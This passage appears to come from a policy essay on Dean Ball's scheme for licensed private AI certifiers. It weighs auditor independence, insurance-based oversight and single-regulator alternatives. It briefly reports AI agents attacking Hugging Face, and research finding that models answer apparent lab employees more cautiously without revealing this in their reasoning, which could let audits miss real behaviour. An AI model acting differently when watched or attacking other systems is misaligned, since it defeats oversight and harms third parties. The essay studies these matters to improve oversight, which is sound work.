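A federal agency or a council of appointed officials could license these bodies, as regulators license accountants. Ball imagines one body for cyber risks, another for biological risks and a third for AI that helps to build its successors. The 2025 proposal relied on competition to stop certifying bodies from becoming slow and expensive. If each body has its own subject, developers may have less choice between them, unless the government licenses several bodies for each subject.

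The largest change is in developers' incentives to take part. Government could make certification compulsory for the biggest companies, reward it with a safe harbor, or buy AI models only from certified developers. Ball adds that large businesses might avoid uncertified models anyway, and that an uncertified developer would struggle to get insurance. These incentives partly answer Leicht's objection that the scheme depends on developers continuing to fear lawsuits. A developer that wants government contracts has a reason to stay certified even if it never expects to be sued.

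Ball described the Great American AI Act as "very close" to what he wanted, though imperfect. The act is stricter than his essay in one respect, because its IVOs would judge from the start whether a developer's framework is adequate. Anthropic wants to go further than either. The Assembly privacy committee quotes a June 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argues that government should be able to block or reverse the release of a frontier model that fails safety tests. Ball's essay does not give the certifying bodies that power.

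### What remains of the original seven elements

Every version includes government approval of private assessors, but most weaken or drop the safe harbor that Ball originally used to attract developers.

| Text | Effect of a certificate or audit | What remains of Ball's seven elements |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813, March 2025 | A certificate is a full defense to injury and property claims, except for intentional misconduct. | Licensing, voluntary certification, loss of certificates, and license renewal and revocation all remain. The shield becomes an affirmative defense, with a narrower exception for misconduct. |
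| SB 813, May 2025 | The court presumes that the developer took reasonable care until it accepts evidence to the contrary. | The same elements remain, with a much weaker shield that needs no separate exception for misconduct. |
| SB 813, January 2026 | A certificate has no stated effect on lawsuits. | Licensing, voluntary certification and loss of certificates remain. |
| SB 813 as signed | An audit is relevant evidence but does not decide a case. | The state approves private assessors and can end their designation. Audits are voluntary, and there are no certificates. |
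| Great American AI Act draft and FRONTIER Act | Audits are a legal duty for the companies covered. | Licensing and government supervision of private bodies remain. Taking part is no longer voluntary. |
| Ball's June 2026 essay | Certification could be compulsory, or could bring a safe harbor or access to government contracts. | Licensing, audits and certificates that a developer can lose all remain. The safe harbor is optional. |

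## Would the certifying bodies be independent and strict enough?

Every version of the proposal leaves much of the judgment about safety to private assessors, so its success depends heavily on whether they would fail a large developer that deserved to fail. Ball does not settle who would pay them in his April paper. He expects certifying bodies to compete on cost and notes that philanthropists are eager to fund AI governance. Under the bills that followed, developers would typically choose their own assessor and pay its fees.

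### How a certifying body could become lenient

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) that this arrangement would lower standards. Suppose three certifying bodies compete for six frontier developers. One body fails a developer, the developer moves to a rival the next year, and the other bodies notice. The most forgiving body could end up with the most clients even if nobody took a bribe. Weil thinks a liability shield would make this worse, because developers would aim only to qualify for it.

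His precedent is the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks chose and paid the agencies that graded the mortgage securities they issued, so they could shop around for a good grade. US securities regulators had formally recognized the leading agencies since the 1970s, but the agencies still gave top grades to securities that later collapsed.

The small number of frontier developers adds to the problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), whose more than 40 authors include Ball and Weil, says that in other industries a client can threaten an auditor's independence once it provides about 10 or 15 percent of the auditor's annual fees. If one body certified all six frontier developers for equal fees, each developer would provide about 17 percent of the body's income. If three bodies split the work evenly, each developer would provide half of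 its certifier's income. Competition between certifying bodies therefore makes each body depend more on each client. The paper suggests that frontier auditors may need a higher threshold, or customers outside frontier AI.

Assessors also depend on developers for access. In 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Stan (2026) reported in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that the inquiry used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. It also relied on a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. An evaluator that expects to need such help again has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer, though the credits don't show that METR was lenient with OpenAI.

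Philanthropy could replace the fees, but donors can have conflicts too. Joe Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) traces links between the industry and the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations, through shared donors and staff who move between labs, charities and evaluators. In a follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he criticizes the forum's independence standard because its employment check misses recent jobs at a developer, past consulting and pending job offers, and because donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

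The same few organizations appear in several roles. The funders of AVERI, the nonprofit that led the auditing paper, include Fathom, the AI Underwriting Company, and current and former non-executive employees of frontier developers, according to Fortune (2026). The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that Fathom was "an entity with hopes of becoming an MRO" when it sponsored SB 813. These ties make Ball's requirement of "demonstrated independence from industry" hard to meet, though they don't prove that anyone has softened a finding.

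In the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories call on developers to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. The proposed conditions would bar developers from owning or governing these evaluators, having other significant business with them, or making any payment depend on their findings. This would rule out the most obvious conflicts of interest, but a developer could still choose a friendlier evaluator next time.

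Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors who have a desk at a company and go to staff drinks find it hard to criticize people who have become almost their friends. But he also says that auditors need access to people more than to documents.

### Ball's answers

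Ball replies that companies capture public regulators too, often without corruption. Officials in a complex technical field tend to defer to the companies they oversee, because the companies know more. A single AI regulator would also attract lobbying from the professions that AI threatens, whereas technology companies, in Ball's account, have rarely lobbied in recent decades for rules that keep out competitors.

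This is a fair warning about public regulators, but it doesn't show that private ones would do better. A certifying body would face the same gap in knowledge, and it could also lose clients, which a government agency cannot. It might overlook dangerous products to keep those clients, whereas lawyers or doctors might persuade a public regulator to restrict useful ones.

Ball also argues that private bodies can pay and equip experts better than government can. He was less sure of this in 2025, when he conceded in a footnote that the British and American AI safety institutes had, by most accounts, hired able staff. In his June 2026 essay in Hyperdimensional, he writes that senior officials have since fired the new head of the American institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, within days of the appointment. The new head had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Ball adds that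 the center's staff reportedly spent much of the crisis over frontier models under a stop-work order.

That history supports Ball's doubts about government, but it also weakens the case for the federal version of his scheme, because the Great American AI Act draft would have the same Center license the private bodies. Weil argues that any government able to reliably spot a lax certifying body would need enough expertise and independence to do much of the certifying itself. He overstates this somewhat, since checking a sample of audits takes fewer experts than carrying out all of them, but the officials would still have to be able to recognize a weak test of a frontier model.

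Ball's main safeguard against leniency is that every developer loses its safe harbor when its certifying body loses its license. This should make developers wary of a body with a bad reputation, but it could also encourage them to choose the same one. If five of six developers used the same body, and the commission found that it had ignored serious breaches by one of them, revoking the license would expose all five to lawsuits, including the four that had not committed those breaches. The remaining bodies might not have the staff to recertify them quickly. Officials who feared for the industry might issue a warning instead, and developers who expected that would feel safer with the popular body than with a small, strict one.

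The threat would work better if developers were spread across several bodies, but the scheme doesn't guarantee this. Lesser penalties would also help. A commission could fine a body, stop it from taking new clients, or give innocent developers a few months to move. Ball's outline gives the commission no such options, though the Great American AI Act draft allows suspensions. Under that draft, a developer whose assessor lost its license would have to find another, but it wouldn't lose a liability shield because the draft doesn't offer one.

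An evolutionary game theory model in *Both eyes open* (Bova 2024) gives some support to punishing lax auditors. In the model, companies and auditors gradually adopt whichever strategies benefit them most, and the government wants to encourage auditing but cannot tell good auditors from bad ones. If the government mainly rewards auditors for catching unsafe behavior, companies adjust their conduct to the quality of the audits. Auditors then find little to catch and stop investing in better methods. Rewarding auditors by default, and withholding the reward when they miss something they should have found, works better in the model.

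Ball's rule that a certifying body loses its license for negligence resembles that penalty, although his scheme includes no government reward. Both penalties depend on somebody discovering what the auditor missed. That may be easy after a public disaster, but a body could be lax for years without one.

### Is there anything solid to certify?

When Ball first published the proposal in Hyperdimensional, a reader objected that no AI safety assessment was nearly good enough to justify a certificate. Miles Brundage, a former policy chief at OpenAI who later founded AVERI, thought the proposal had appealing properties. He and Ball debated its details in comments on a shared document without reaching a conclusion, and Brundage published the exchange as *Dialogue with Dean Ball on his Private Governance Proposal*.

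The two men's later auditing paper largely supports the reader's objection. Brundage and colleagues say that frontier AI auditing, as they define it, does not yet exist. Most outside evaluators had no more access than ordinary users, and developers sometimes reported outside tests without saying who performed them or how. Companies often updated their systems without having the assessment repeated. The field probably employed only a few hundred people full time.

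The evaluators also paid much more attention to models than to how companies manage risk. An audit can be accurate about a well-guarded public chatbot and still miss a more dangerous internal model with wider permissions. The authors therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, as Ball does, and they propose four levels of assurance to show how strong a conclusion an audit can support. The costs and dates below are their rough estimates from January 2026.

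| Level | What the auditors do | What they could still miss | Cost and feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | They test one system for a few weeks or months and rely heavily on what the company tells them. | Undisclosed systems, or practices that differ from the company's documents | $300,000–$600,000; already feasible |
| 2. Moderate | They spend months examining one or more systems in depth, repeating some of the company's tests and interviewing staff. | Problems in areas they did not sample, or sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more; feasible by mid-2026 with investment |
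| 3. High | They monitor the company for years, with full access to its models and authority to examine anything. | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year; possibly early 2027 |
| 4. Very high | Several independent teams check hardware and records continuously and make unannounced inspections. | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year; possibly late 2027 |

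The authors recommend the first level as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. A first-level auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. That finding is useful, but Ball's safe harbor would cover misuse of all the company's models between annual audits. A legislature that granted it for a first-level audit would be relying on too little evidence for that much protection.

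A company that spends $1 billion a year on AI can probably afford an audit. Access, trained people and reliable methods are scarcer than money. According to Krywko, there was still no standard for a rigorous audit in September 2026. In August 2026, the nonprofit lab Transluce reported that frontier models behave somewhat differently depending on who they identify as the user, and tend to answer AI lab employees more cautiously. The differences were small on average, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said that the visible reasoning of newer models no longer shows that they have identified the user. An auditor may therefore see better behavior than the public does and have no easy way to tell.

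### Who writes the rules?

Under Ball's 2026 version, a developer could write itself an easy safety framework and pass its audits by following it. Ball raises this objection in Hyperdimensional and calls it legitimate. He answers that nobody knows how to write an excellent safety standard yet, that the leading developers are best placed to write a good one, and that only experience will improve it. He also thinks there is too little time to wait for something better.

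That is a reasonable argument for starting with the developers' frameworks, but a weaker one for attaching a liability shield to them, because a company could earn a certificate by keeping its promises, however modest they were. The FRONTIER Act's review of the frameworks themselves would help, but only for the largest developers.

Fathom describes the assessor's job differently from Ball. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece by a Fathom staff member, calls independent verification a "crash test of the products themselves" rather than an audit of whether a lab kept its word. Crash testers know roughly what happens in a collision and can repeat it, but evaluators of frontier models are still working out which tests predict harm outside the laboratory.

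### Would insurers be stricter?

Weil would keep private oversight but give the job to insurers. Developers would have to carry liability insurance, and insurers would assess each company before setting a price. An insurer would lose money on claims if it underestimated the danger and lose the customer if it overestimated it. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay claims. Each policy would cover the whole company for a year, and a major change, such as a new frontier training run, would trigger a new assessment.

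Supporters of private certification often cite Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark appears on billions of products. Weil points out that it began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers, who lost money when buildings burned. Manufacturers now pay for the tests, but he thinks this works because a faulty toaster would usually hurt the people who bought it. But much of the harm from AI would fall on people who never bought anything from the developer.

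Insurers may also care about harms that a single developer would ignore. An essay published by LawAI gives the example of a fire-resistant house, which also protects the neighbors. The owner has little reason to pay for their safety, but an insurer that covers most of the street does. An insurer that covers several AI developers might likewise pay for safety research that helps them all.

This design depends on the lawsuits that Ball's full safe harbor would block, and it is weakest against the largest disasters. Weil notes that COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, more than any private insurer could pay. An insurer facing a loss that size would go bankrupt however carefully it had set the premium, so it has no more at stake than a paid auditor. Weil would keep public oversight for such risks and make insurers liable for false risk assessments. He also suggests making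 all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe that any one of them causes, as US nuclear operators do.

Insurers might not want to cover AI risks. Brundage and colleagues report that some already exclude AI-related harms altogether, and CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* warns that for many businesses an uninsurable activity is effectively prohibited. Weil replies that insurers covered satellite launches before they had any record of losses, and that Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. Munich Re's policies cover much smaller losses than a mass cyberattack would cause. If no insurer offered the required coverage, the mandate would become a ban. Weil partly accepts this, since he thinks a company that cannot afford the premium for a dangerous practice should change course.

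### One body instead of several

Another solution is to have only one certifying body. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that oversees US brokerage firms. Firms that deal with the public generally have to join, their fees help fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it and approves its rules. With an AI equivalent, developers could not choose a more lenient certifier, and none could threaten to leave.

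The industry as a whole could still influence a body it paid for. A single body would also be the kind of monopoly Ball objects to, and the government could hardly revoke its license without a replacement. Fathom, like Ball, wants a competitive market of licensed organizations.

Brundage and colleagues propose a compromise that keeps competing auditors but puts a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" above them, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after accounting scandals such as Enron's. The government would approve the new body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want to make auditors less financially dependent on developers, perhaps through an industry levy or a fund that a regulator administers. At their third level of assurance, someone other than the audited company has to pay. If the regulator also assigned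 the auditors, a developer could no longer reward a lenient one with repeat business. Brundage and colleagues found little evidence on which payment model works best and did not recommend one.

In a smaller step, California Governor Newsom signed, besides SB 813, the companion law that sets up a registry of AI evaluators, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). A registry makes it easier to see who the evaluators are, but it does not change who hires them.

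### The case for a middle path

Supporters of licensed private assessors point to other industries. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that Boeing does not decide alone whether a new plane is safe, and that public companies do not audit their own accounts. But Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work, and Enron as a warning about auditors who depend on a few large clients. Governments still kept outside checks after both failures. After Enron, Congress kept private auditors and tightened their supervision.

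Another argument for dividing the work is political. If the government both ran the audits and controlled releases, a single institution would have great power over the technology. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision partly for this reason. Their argument became stronger when the government restricted model releases in June 2026.

Customers might put some pressure on the certifying bodies to be strict. Brundage told Fortune that business customers could demand audits before buying, and Ball has made a similar point. But customers would mostly look for risks to themselves. A bank choosing a model, for example, has less reason to ask whether strangers could use it to attack a hospital.

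Even a somewhat lenient private assessor could improve on voluntary testing, in which developers decide who sees what, because a legal right to inspect records might let it find problems that outsiders would miss. Leniency is more dangerous when the assessor's approval also blocks lawsuits, because people harmed by carelessness that the assessor overlooked may then have no way to hold the developer to account.
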